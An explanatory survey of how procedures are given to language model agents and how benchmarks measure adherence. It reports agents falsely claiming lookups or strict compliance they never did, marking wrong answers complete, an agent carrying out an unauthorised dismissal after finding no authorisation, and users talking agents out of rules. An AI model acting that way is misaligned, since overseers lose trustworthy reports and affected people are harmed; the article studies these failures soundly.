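# Expert procedures for language model agents: written into prompts and scaffolds, or trained into the model

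## What an expert procedure is and where an agent can hold it

An expert procedure is the ordered set of steps, checks and branch conditions that a skilled person follows to do a class of tasks. Nurses, auditors and insurance staff work by such procedures, some written down and many only in people's heads. A standard operating procedure (SOP) is one that an organisation has written down and made the required way to do a task. Organisations now hand some of this work to language model agents, which are programs in which a language model uses software tools to work through a task over many steps. An organisation can make such an agent work as the experts do in two broad ways. It can write the procedure down and supply it every time the agent runs, or it can train the model until it behaves that way without being given the instructions.

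Take a claims handler at an insurance company. A customer reports a loss, and the handler goes through a routine that fits on one page:

| Step | What the handler does | Where the routine goes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim type | Identifies the loss as motor, property, health or liability | Step 2 |
| 2. Documents | Checks the file against the list for that type | Complete: step 3. Incomplete: ask for the missing papers, then step 2 again |
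| 3. Coverage | Looks up the policy and reads its terms and exclusions | Covered: step 4. Excluded: refusal, end. Unsure: step 5 |
| 4. Settlement | Makes an offer | Accepted: payment, end. Counter-offer: step 4 again |
| 5. Escalation | Passes the file to a senior colleague | End |

The table can be written as a graph. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) defines a procedure as F = (N, E, n₀, T, D). N is the set of nodes, each of which belongs to either the agent or the user and has a template for what happens there. E is the set of edges, the arrows between nodes, some with a condition attached ("documents missing"). The routine starts at n₀ and stops at one of the end points in T, which may mean success, abandonment or escalation. D is the set of decision hubs, the agent's nodes with several arrows leading out,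 whose conditions divide up the possible states of the conversation. In the claims routine, steps 2, 3 and 4 are decision hubs.

The number of possible routes grows quickly as a procedure branches. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,381 different routes from start to finish in a fuller claims routine with 55 nodes and six decision hubs, excluding routes that loop. A graph also includes only what somebody managed to state. An experienced handler knows which repair estimates look inflated and when a missing document does not matter, and perhaps little of that gets written down.

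### What an agent consists of

A language model takes in a text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and don't change in ordinary use, and on the prompt, the text it receives on this occasion. The context window is the largest amount of text the model can take in at once, including the instructions, the conversation so far, and the contents of any files. Operators usually put their standing instructions in a system prompt, which stays at the top throughout.

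The model only produces text. The scaffold, ordinary software around the model, turns some of that text into action. When the model writes a request to look up a policy, the scaffold runs the query, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes this loop as oₜ → rₜ → aₜ → oₜ₊₁, where an observation leads to reasoning, then an action, then the next observation. The full record of a run's messages, tool calls and results is its trajectory.

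The model retains nothing between calls except what the scaffold puts back into the prompt. An instruction that has to hold for a whole claim must therefore either be in the prompt at every call where it matters or be trained into the weights. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction between passive knowledge, which training has put into the weights, and active knowledge, which the agent obtains while it runs. They also point out that tools alone are not enough. An agent may have access to the policy database and still lack the rule to query it before promising anything.

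### Where the routine can live

The simplest arrangement puts the whole procedure into the system prompt. In the version Dennis and colleagues tested, the model receives every node, edge, condition and end point of the flowchart as structured text, along with the conversation so far. Each reply takes one model call, in which the model works out for itself where it is in the claim and what comes next.

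An insurer that doesn't want all forty of its routines in the prompt on every call can store each as a skill, a folder of written instructions with optional scripts and examples. According to *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the context window at start-up holds only the name and a short description of each installed skill. When a theft claim comes in and the model judges the claims skill relevant, it loads the main instruction file into the context. Further files, such as one on exclusions for stolen vehicles, enter only if the model opens them, and a script can run without its text entering the context. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill partly by when it loads: an SOP that the agent fetches from a library when the case calls for it is a skill, while a general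 instruction present from the start of every session is a prompt. Loading on demand adds a step before the procedure begins, because the model has to recognise that the skill applies.

A role scaffold divides the routine among several model instances, each prompted to act in one role, such as intake clerk, coverage analyst or settlement officer. An instance receives only its own job description and what the others pass on, so the coverage analyst may get a summary of the claim but not the customer's own words.

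An orchestrator is software that keeps the flowchart outside the model and tracks the claim's progress through it. Dennis and colleagues built one with LangGraph, a widely used framework for such programs. At each of the agent's nodes, the orchestrator inserts that node's template into the system prompt, and the model writes its reply without the rest of the graph in its context. At a decision hub, the orchestrator makes an additional model call only to choose the next edge.

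The last place an agent can hold a procedure is the model's weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of the wanted behaviour. Dennis and colleagues had a large model write conversations that followed routes through a flowchart, trained a much smaller model on them, and then ran the small model with a one-line system prompt such as "You are a helpful travel booking assistant". The small model receives the customer's messages but none of the procedure's steps. The examples can also come from people's past work. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on historical warranty claims, whose proposed corrective actions closely match the format and categories of earlier claims handling. The model covers one intermediate task in the workflow, and the match does not show that it reached its answers the way the staff did.

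Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it uses the model's own attempts instead of examples. The model attempts many claims, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Some researchers start with a written skill in the prompt and train until the model can do without it, which they call internalisation. Badhe and colleagues list the system Skill0 in this category. At run time, a model trained this way, like the fine-tuned model, receives little beyond the claimant's messages and any tool results.

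These arrangements are points on a range, and working systems mix them. A skill that contains a script leaves part of the routine to ordinary code. A model that gets the entire routine as text still depends on training, because that is how it learned to follow written instructions. Training can also depend on someone writing the routine down first. For the small model of Dennis and colleagues, somebody had to draw a flowchart before there were any conversations to train on. It therefore makes more sense to ask where each part of a routine is held than to look for a single location. An insurer might train a model to use the right tone in letters, keep the coverage rules in a skill that lawyers can edit, and enforce the payment limit in code.

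Both approaches have precedents. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. MYCIN, from Stanford University, recommended antibiotics using several hundred rules developed with physicians. Anyone could read and correct such rules, but the interviews took a long time and specialists often could not explain how they judged a hard case. Zhou and colleagues find a similar trade-off in skills that experts write by hand, which are precise but slow to produce and maintain. Imitation learning avoids the interviews by learning a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, from recordings of an expert at work. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained ALVINN, a neural network, to steer a van using camera images paired with a human driver's steering. Good drivers seldom drift off the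 road, so the recordings held few examples of getting back onto it, and Pomerleau had to add artificial ones.

### Deciding correctly and following the routine

An agent can decide a claim correctly without following the procedure. Suppose a customer reports a stolen car and the agent approves the claim. Her policy covers theft, so the decision is right. But the agent never opened the policy; it approved because theft claims in its training examples usually ended in approval. The agent achieved outcome success (a correct final answer or final state) without process adherence (carrying out the steps that the procedure prescribes), and its approval is an ungrounded answer. If the next caller's policy has lapsed, this agent will probably approve that claim too. The opposite failure also occurs, when an agent takes every step in order but misreads an exclusion clause and makes the wrong decision.

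Dennis and colleagues print a transcript that is close to the stolen-car case. A caller gives her name and policy number, and the fine-tuned agent replies that it has confirmed her Premium policy with comprehensive coverage. The test scenario did specify that coverage, but the transcript contains no lookup, and as Dennis and colleagues describe it, the set-up at run time consisted only of a user and the model. The agent then promises a rental car at up to $40 a day. On the same scenario, an orchestrated agent built on a far larger model wrote "reviewing account" in its reply and confirmed $50 a day. The printed scenario gives no rental figure. The problem is therefore not limited to procedures trained into the weights. Scoring can also miss it, because a grader that reads only the conversation cannot tell whether the agent looked something up or only claimed to. The language model that graded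 these conversations gave the fine-tuned agent 5 out of 5 for task success.

### What deployed teams do now

Most of the teams that researchers have interviewed keep the procedure out of the model's weights. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the builders of 20 agents that were in production or final pilots (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). They also surveyed 306 practitioners and analysed the 86 responses about deployed systems. In 14 of the 20 interview cases, the team used an off-the-shelf model without tuning its weights. Five teams fine-tuned models on examples, three of them only for selected enterprise clients. Four of these five used the tuned models alongside off-the-shelf ones. One team, working on scientific discovery, used a model trained by reinforcement learning.

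Teams mostly write the routine into the scaffold and the prompt. Sixteen of the 20 teams set the sequence of tasks in advance. One of them has an insurance agent that always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, with freedom only inside each step. That team learns of errors late, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients, so it cannot wait for outcomes to judge whether the steps are sound. In the survey, 68% of deployed systems run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. People wrote the prompts by hand, with or without a model's help, in 79% of cases. About half of the prompts were shorter than 500 tokens, less than a page, but roughly one in eight exceeded 10,000, and the interviews suggest that the long ones grew as teams kept adding exceptions and guardrails.

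Teams said they left the weights alone because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning take a lot of work, which they have to repeat when a new version of the underlying model comes out. Prompts have some of the same problem. Pan and colleagues also report that teams kept old models running beside new ones because their prompts and scaffolds had come to depend on the old models' behaviour. Response time was a reason to tune weights, and three of the four teams with a firm limit on it did so.

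All of this describes practice and is weak evidence about what works best. Fifteen of the 20 teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark, relying on live comparisons between versions, user feedback and monitoring. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and at events for agent builders, the interviewed teams were concentrated in the Americas, and the sample leaves out projects that failed before deployment. Even if the sample were random, the 95% interval for 14 out of 20 would run from just under half to about 85%. Pan and colleagues ask readers not to treat their figures as fixed prevalence estimates. Their two samples also differ sharply on a related question, since 17 of the 20 interviewed teams had built their own scaffold, while 61% of the survey's deployed systems ran on a third-party framework.

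## Deciding what counts as following the procedure, and how often agents manage it

Anyone who tests whether an agent followed a procedure has to decide what evidence counts. For the stolen-car claim, a tester could check the claims database afterwards to see whether the payment is right, read the log of tool calls to see whether the agent opened the policy before approving anything, or have another language model grade the transcript. These methods can give different results for the same run, so any comparison of prompts, scaffolds and trained models depends on which method the researchers chose.

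### Checking the final state

In Tau-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues released in 2024, an agent serves a simulated shop or airline customer under a policy a few pages long. The grader compares the database at the end of the run with the one a correct run would leave. This check is easy to run and repeatable, and it accepts any sequence of actions that leads to the right result.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to office work. The researchers work for Surge AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. The agent works in a simulated company with files, email, chat and a calendar, and has to follow the company's handbook. In one task, it schedules exit interviews for staff leaving a fictional university. Python code checks that the three required interviews are in the right slots, that the calendar has gone from 283 events to exactly 286,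 and that the mailbox still holds its original seven messages. Of the benchmark's 824 criteria, 232 concern things the agent should not do.

A final-state check can still pass an agent that skipped a step. In another of these tasks, the handbook requires a lab result no more than six months old before the agent asks an insurer to approve a drug. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the lab file. The result was one day too old, so the run failed. If the clinic had drawn the blood a few days later, the same run would have met the six-month rule by luck. How often a skipped step goes unnoticed therefore depends on the mix of test cases. If nine out of ten test claims have valid documents, an agent that never looks at documents will be right about them nine times out of ten. The final state also doesn't show whether the agent did the required look-ups before refusing a request or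 just guessed.

### Checking the order of the tool calls

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) close part of this gap in *AgentOrca*, an earlier version of the benchmark they now call SOPBench. They write every procedure twice, once in plain language for the agent and once as code in a separate program that serves as the answer key. To book a driving test, for example, the agent must establish that the user is at least 16, is eligible for the test and has asked for a valid slot. The test cases vary which of these conditions hold. The agent should book the test if all three do and refuse otherwise, so an agent that always complies or always refuses will fail some cases.

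Each condition cᵢ has an outcome rᵢ, which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A function φ combines the outcomes into a single verdict on whether the agent may act. For the driving test, φ = r₁ × r₂ × r₃. Other rules require only one of several conditions, or require the agent to check them in a fixed order. A run passes only if it meets three tests:

- The agent never takes the main action while φ is 0.
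- The final database matches the one the program produces.
- The agent made every look-up that the action depends on before it acted.

For the last test, Li and colleagues use a directed graph of actions, with arrows showing which checks must come before which actions. This lets them detect an agent that guesses correctly without making the required checks. Other researchers write such ordering rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements like "A happens before B".

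The graph can show that a look-up happened, but not that the agent used the result. It also contains only the routes its author thought of, so an agent that confirms a user's age from a scanned document could fail if the graph lists only the database query. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by allowing a set of acceptable look-ups for each condition. Some steps, such as an experienced claims handler deciding that a repair estimate looks inflated, involve no tool call, so the log doesn't record them. The graph also doesn't cover what the agent tells the customer.

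### Asking a model to grade the transcript

A language model can grade things that code handles badly, such as whether a letter explains a refusal clearly, and it's quick to set up because a paragraph of instructions replaces hundreds of hand-written checks. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested the idea on chat answers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. However, model graders tended to favour longer answers and were sensitive to the order of the answers.

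Agreement about which of two chat answers is better is weak evidence that a grader can judge whether an agent followed a procedure. The fault is often a missing step, and the agent's own text often suggests that the step was done. Panavas and colleagues report that nearly every failed run ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. Gemini 3.5 Flash had not read the lab file but said it had processed the case strictly by the book. As with the claims agent that scored 5 out of 5, a grader would need the tool log to catch this. Even with the log, someone needs to compare the grader's verdicts with human ones on a sample of runs.

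Grader errors can shrink or even reverse the measured gap between two agents. Let p be the true share of runs that follow the procedure, s the share of good runs that the grader passes, and f the share of bad runs that it passes. The reported score is then p × s + (1 − p) × f. With s at 95% and f at 20%, an agent that follows the procedure in 36% of its runs scores 47%, and one that follows it in 50% scores 57.5%. The gap shrinks from 14 points to 10.5, but the order is still right. If the weaker agent writes more convincing reports, so that the grader passes 40% of its bad runs, it scores about 60% and ranks first. This is a concern when a study compares a small fine-tuned model with a large prompted one, because the two write differently.

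### The benchmarks and their scores

Two of the main benchmarks have almost the same name. *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the current version of the one just described. *SOP-Bench*, with a hyphen, comes from Amazon (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026). A third, *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), draws on real business data.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Procedures | What the test looks at |
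|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench | Over 900, in seven customer service domains | Rules for each service, with 167 tools in total | Rules kept, final database, order of look-ups |
| SOP-Bench | 2,411 | 12 industrial procedures, 653 to 4,492 tokens long | Whether the final output matches the answer key |
| SOP-Maze | 397, with 3,422 subtasks | 23 business scenarios | Choices among many options and along deep branches |
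| HANDBOOK.md | 65 | Handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, a different one for each task | Required actions done, prohibited actions avoided |

In all four, the model gets the procedure as text, so the scores don't measure how well a model would do with the procedure trained into its weights. HANDBOOK.md's 65 handbooks are altered copies of ten originals, with different spending limits, deadlines and approvers, so a model trained on an original would go wrong wherever the copy differs.

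Li and colleagues tested 18 models on SOPBench. Reasoning models such as o4-mini-high, which work through a problem at length before answering, did best. Other strong models passed 30% to 50% of cases, and small ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters did much worse. Users could also easily talk agents into ignoring the rules. These results date from June 2025 and the models are now old, but the benchmark is still in use. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) ran six models on it to study procedures compiled into executable pseudo-code.

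Amazon's SOP-Bench covers longer industrial routines, from checking patient intake forms to classifying dangerous goods. Experts wrote the first draft of each procedure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then refined the drafts and generated the tools and test data, which the experts checked. Claude 4 Opus had the best average score, 72.4%, in a ReAct agent, which alternates written reasoning with tool calls. The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 68.3% in the same agent. Scores varied widely by task. Several models got all or nearly all patient intake cases right, while the best score on know-your-business checks, in which a bank verifies a corporate customer, was 58%. The scaffold could matter as much as the model. On aircraft inspection, Claude 4 Opus scored 97% as a ReAct agent and 45% with plain function calling.

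These figures have known problems. Nandi and colleagues score only the final output, so an agent can pass by guessing. They acknowledge this and invite others to add measures of planning and tool use. The tools are also mock-ups that return stored answers, which makes runs repeatable but leaves out the outages and odd responses of live systems. The paper also reports Claude 4 Opus's score inconsistently, as 73.8% in the discussion and 72.4% in the tables. The thirteen individual results (one procedure has two versions) average about 72.4%.

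A larger problem is the paper's claim that newer models can do worse. The abstract compares Claude 4 Opus with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is a smaller class of model. Within the same class, the drop is about four points for Opus and five for Sonnet. The standard error on the Opus average is eight points, because procedures vary so much in difficulty. Both generations were tested on the same procedures, so a paired comparison would be more precise, but the evidence for a decline is still weak.

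Some of the difficulty in SOP-Bench comes from the tools rather than the procedure. The video annotation task gives the agent 26 tools, but it needs only six. When Nandi and colleagues removed the other 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 20.8% to 37%. An organisation whose agent scores low on a procedure should probably check the tool list before rewriting the procedure.

According to Nandi and colleagues, SOP-Maze has no tools for an agent to call, so it tests whether a model can read a complicated procedure and decide what to do, but not whether it can carry out the steps. Wang and colleagues find that nearly all leading models struggle with it.

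HANDBOOK.md is the hardest of the four to pass, partly because of its scoring rule. A typical run takes about 17 steps and 30 tool calls, and it passes only if the agent meets every criterion. Runs have 12.7 criteria on average. In July 2026 the best of 30 model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of runs. If the criteria were independent, an agent that met each one about 92% of the time would get roughly that score. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed criterion per run, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting rose from 21.9% to about 46% and GPT-5.5 rose from 21.5% to about 32%, which put two nearly tied models about 14 points apart.

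The right rule depends on what the agent missed. Panavas and colleagues argue that the missed item is often a control, such as an approval or a hold, and that a workflow with one broken control has failed. Treating one broken control as failure seems right for payments and dismissals. But they don't report how often agents missed a control rather than something minor, so readers can't tell how much of the gap is dangerous.

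Scores have risen since. The leaderboard page for Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a related set of tests, also lists HANDBOOK.md results from autumn 2026:

| Model | Score on HANDBOOK.md |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 44% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 33.9% |

The best score in June 2026 was 21.9%, so the top score has more than doubled within months if Surge AI still uses the strict rule. Part of the rise may come from training on the test itself. The altered handbooks protect against a model that has seen only the ten originals, but Surge AI published all 65 tasks with their grading code, in a format meant for reinforcement learning as well as testing. There's no evidence that any developer trained on them. Small differences between models also mean little, because with 65 tasks, chance could move a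 score near 36% by 6 to 12 points in either direction, depending on how much the four runs of each task agree. Rankings also differ between tests. GPT-6 Astra leads Surge AI's ComplexConstraints, a test of instructions whose conditions depend on each other, with 70.8%, while no OpenAI model is among the six listed for HANDBOOK.md.

### Passing once and passing every time

An average pass rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or different ones on each attempt. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with tau-bench to measure this. It is the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, so it rises as k grows, while pass^k falls. Testers estimate pass^k by running each task n times, counting the c successes and computing C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick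 k runs out of n. With five successes in eight runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 10/28, or about 36%.

If an agent has a 60% chance of success on every task and the runs are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%. Such an agent would be close to useless for a company whose customers expect the same answer each time they ask.

Real results usually fall less steeply, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 30% on the other half still averages 60%, but its pass^8 is (0.9⁸ + 0.3⁸) / 2, or about 22%. If it always succeeded on 60% of the tasks and never on the rest, its pass^8 would be 60%. In 2024, GPT-4o passed a little over 60% of single runs on tau-bench's retail tasks, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. So the runs were far from independent. If the agent succeeded or failed at a task once, it was much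 more likely to do the same on another run.

A trap in a task can make the same model fail every time. In one HANDBOOK.md task, GPT-5.5 dismissed an employee without the required authorisation in every run that Panavas and colleagues examined. In working systems, failures can also share other causes, such as a model update or a faulty database that affects all of a day's claims.

If an agent fails the same cases every time, rerunning it won't help, and the organisation should check the rule or information those cases depend on. If it fails different cases each time, running it twice and sending disagreements to a person will catch many of the failures.

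There is little evidence on consistency so far. Panavas and colleagues ran every task four times but report only the average. For Claude Fable 5, that average is 36.2%, or 94 successes in 260 runs. The model could have passed 23 tasks all four times and one task twice, or it could have failed every task at least once. Its pass^4 could therefore be anywhere from zero to 35%.

### Where runs go wrong

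Agents often act too early, on orders from someone without the authority to give them. In the dismissal task, the handbook names two people who can authorise an involuntary termination. A vice-president who is neither of them sends an email demanding an immediate termination. GPT-5.5 revoked the employee's access, requested final pay and announced the departure to colleagues. In the run with the highest reasoning setting, it searched for written authorisation from the two named people, found none and went ahead anyway.

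Agents also take the wrong branch after doing the right check. One finance handbook requires a manager's approval for unexplained items above $5,000. For an item of $7,500, the approval came from the junior analyst who had spent the money. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up five people's profiles to find out who he was, then confused him with the finance controller in its reasoning and cleared the item. A check on the order of calls would have found no error, because none of the look-ups was missing. Wang and colleagues describe related errors in SOP-Maze, where models lose track of the route through the procedure, misread the turns of a real conversation, or get times and sums wrong.

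Another pattern in HANDBOOK.md is that agents skip checks, as with the unread lab file. Wrong refusals get less attention, although they drive customers away. SOPBench detects them by including cases in which the agent should act. Some HANDBOOK.md tasks similarly include a legitimate change to the rules, such as an email from the handbook's author, and an agent that sticks to the old text fails.

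Little is known about how common each failure is. Panavas and colleagues say that most of the failed runs they read fit a few patterns, but they give no counts. The SOP-Bench results do allow an estimate of how often agents mark a task complete when their answer is wrong, because Nandi and colleagues record both completion and correctness. As a ReAct agent, Claude 4 Opus marked practically every task complete, but on average more than a quarter of its answers were wrong, including 69% on the know-your-business checks.

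Panavas and colleagues suggest a common cause, which is that a model treats the handbook as one more document it has read, and the handbook influences it less as the run gets longer and other messages come in. The transcripts fit this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis because the study didn't vary the length of the run or the distance between a rule and the action it governs. More reasoning didn't reliably help. A higher reasoning setting raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by three points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered GLM 5.2's by almost three, and differences this small could be due to chance.

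## Writing the procedure so that an agent can use it

The way an organisation writes a procedure affects how well an agent can follow it. The organisation has to decide how much to write, what form to use, and whether an expert or a model should write it. Most of the evidence comes from skills, because their shared file format makes it easy to run the same agent with and without a given skill.

### What a skill file contains

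Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in a skill's folder, which must be named SKILL.md. A first draft for the claims routine could look like this:

```
---
name: claims-handling
description: Handles an insurance claim (motor, property, health or
  liability) from first report to payment, refusal or escalation. Use when
  a customer reports a loss, theft or accident or asks about a claim.
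---

# Claims handling

1. Identify the claim type: motor, property, health or liability.
2. Run scripts/check_documents.py. If papers are missing, ask for them
   by name and run the script again when they arrive.
3. Open the policy and read its terms and exclusions. For a stolen
   vehicle, also read references/stolen-vehicles.md.
   - Covered: go to step 4.
   - Excluded: refuse, naming the clause, and close the claim.
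   - Unsure: go to step 5.
4. Make an offer using assets/offer-letter.md. After a counter-offer,
   repeat this step. After acceptance, pay and close the claim.
5. Pass the file to a senior colleague with a note on what is unclear.

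## Common mistakes
- A customer's word that she has cover does not replace step 3.
```

The part between the dashed lines is the metadata. The name can have up to 64 characters and must match the folder's name. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Everything after the second dashed line is the body. It has no required format, but the specification recommends including steps, examples of inputs and outputs, and common edge cases. This body refers to three other files in the folder: a script for the agent to run, a reference text on stolen vehicles, and a template for the offer letter.

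The name and description are in the agent's context from the start and take up roughly 100 tokens per skill. For an insurer with forty routines, that is about 4,000 tokens, compared with 200,000 for loading all forty bodies at the recommended maximum of 5,000 tokens each. The model reads the body only after it has picked the skill, so a sentence in the body about when to use the skill cannot help it choose. Agent Skills gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description, because it contains almost nothing that a model could match to a request.

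### How much curated skills help

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SOPBench, ran agents on the 87 tasks in *SkillsBench* with and without curated skills. The tasks range from analysing flood data to editing spreadsheets, and all but six would take a specialist at least an hour. A program checks each result. Contributors took the skills from public collections or wrote them from their own experience in the field, and reviewers rejected skills that gave away a task's answer. The task text never mentions the skills. Each of 18 combinations of model and scaffold tried every task three times with the skills and three times without, for 9,396 runs in total.

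Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, but by very different amounts. In the OpenHands scaffold, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained 4.1 percentage points and GLM 5.1 gained 25.7. Li and colleagues also calculate a normalised gain, g = (with − without) / (1 − without), which is the share of the failure rate without skills that the skills removed. It averaged 25.5%.

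Strong models didn't always gain the most. GPT-5.5 in OpenHands had the best result, rising from 51.5% to 67.3% with skills, while Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 8.4 points in the same scaffold. The scaffold also mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 with skills passed 61.2% of runs in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands. A good skill could also make up for a weaker model, as MiniMax M2.7 with skills (34.9%) came out slightly ahead of GLM 5.1 without them (32.7%). Each rate comes from 261 runs and has a margin of about six points either way, so small differences between combinations mean little.

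The gains also varied by field:

| Field | Gain in points | Pass rate without and with skills | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | from 42.0% to 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content | 24.1 | from 23.3% to 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | from 29.5% to 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | from 23.9% to 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | from 19.1% to 33.3% | 9 |
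| Office work | 12.6 | from 40.5% to 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | from 37.6% to 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | from 45.7% to 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialised work that models saw little of in training, and least in areas models already know well, such as programming. That seems plausible, but each field had only 5 to 16 tasks, so the order of the rows is tentative. Office work and finance, the fields closest to claims handling, both gained less than the average.

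An organisation should probably expect a typical skill to add less than 16.6 points. The researchers dropped tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raises the average gain. They also chose skills from the top quarter by quality. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 on their 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. The researchers did not test irrelevant text of the same length as a control, so part of the gain could come from having more text in the context, although irrelevant text seems unlikely to produce gains this large.

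### How much to write

Smaller bundles of skills did better than large ones. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points on average and tasks with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Gains were also smaller with longer skill texts. The gain was 19.0 points for the quarter of tasks with the shortest texts and 21.5 for the next quarter, but 14.5 for most of the longer texts and 0.7 for the longest 5%.

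Li and colleagues did not try a short skill and a long one on the same task, though, and tasks that need more guidance may be harder to help with. The group with the longest texts has only five tasks. The study's settings also include a context limit of 8,000 tokens, beyond which the oldest turns are dropped. If that limit applied to every run, a long skill would have pushed other material out, and would do better in an agent with a larger context limit.

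Szeider (2025), in *CP-Agent*, compared a long and a short prompt on the same problems. His agent turns word problems into constraint programs, which state the conditions a solution, such as a timetable, must meet and leave the search to a solver. He started with a prompt of about 800 lines, with detailed procedures, a catalogue of problem types and debugging advice. He then cut it to under 50 lines, with a few rules, a code template and notes on three common constraints. The short prompt did as well as the long one or better on every measure, although Szeider gives no figures for the comparison. With the short prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all 101 benchmark problems in each of three runs, after Szeider had clarified 31 ambiguous problem statements and corrected 19 reference solutions.

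Two features of this setting favour a short prompt. The agent could learn much of what the debugging advice covered by running its code and reading the error messages. Models' training data also includes a great deal about constraint programming, which Szeider gives as the reason brief guidance was enough. An insurer's internal payment limits are not in that data, so the result is a good reason to cut general knowledge from a procedure, but not to cut the insurer's own rules.

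Anthropic similarly advises skill authors to be concise. Its example of a wordy skill uses about 150 tokens to explain what a PDF is and why one needs a library to read it, when a few lines of code would be enough. It also recommends giving more detailed instructions for tasks that are easier to get wrong. In the claims skill, the author can leave the tone of a letter to the model but should state the payment limit exactly. Authors can also mark required steps with MUST and recommended ones with SHOULD, which has raised scores in some tests.

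A procedure can also give the agent too much to do. In SkillsBench, agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because the skill called for a heavier method than the task needed. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, so some of these cases may be due to chance.

### Who should write it

Having an agent write its own skill could save experts' time, but it can make the agent perform worse than it would with no skill. Li and colleagues tested this with three combinations of model and scaffold. In one session, they told the model to read the task and write a skill for it, but not to solve it. In a second session, a fresh copy of the model attempted the task with that skill available. Compared with having no skill, scores fell by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Curated skills had raised the same three by 18.2 to 24.8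 points.

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. Its benchmark has 382 workplace tasks in six technology jobs, such as data scientist and project manager, and 22 skills, each in a handcrafted and a model-generated version. Of the 13 models tested, 12 did better with the generated version than with the handcrafted one. On average, the models fully passed 34.1% of tasks with no skill, the same share with a handcrafted skill, and 36.8% with a generated one. The paper reports a 2.8-point benefit from skills, but that figure uses whichever version worked better for each model.

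The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Li and colleagues | Belikova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the model works | Many steps, with tools | One answer, without tools |
| How the skill reaches the model | The agent has to find and open it | It is already in the prompt |
| The generated skill | Written by the same model for the task at hand | Written by a leading model as a broad reference |
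| The human alternative | Skills selected for high quality | Narrower texts adapted from public skills |
| Generated skill against none | 8.1 to 11.5 points worse | 2.7 points better |

In the single-answer test, the breadth of the text may matter more than who wrote it. The handcrafted SQL skill covers one job, reading an unfamiliar database and exporting it in a structured format. The generated SQL skill is a seven-section reference on queries, speed and software libraries, so it has a better chance of containing something useful for a varied set of tasks. A model also drafted 288 of the 382 tasks, and a model-written reference may suit those especially well. The lead is small, and it shrinks to about one point when Belikova and colleagues count the share of individual checks passed instead of complete passes.

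The SkillsBench result is hard to interpret for a different reason. Li and colleagues audited some of the runs, and in ten of the twelve that used GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent never opened the skill. An unopened skill should not change the pass rate, so it can't explain a drop of 11 points. Something else about the set-up probably lowered the scores, although the team chose the audited runs for their extreme results and they may not be typical. In the Claude runs, the agent had to write the skill and solve the task in the same trial, and in one case writing the skill used up the run before the agent had produced any answer.

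Some generated skills did contain bad advice. One instructed the agent to convert the coordinates in a 3D scan from millimetres, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. This example is not clear-cut, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well. The best generated skill worked because it listed the exact items that the checker would look for. The session that wrote it had access to the environment in which the agent would later be graded.

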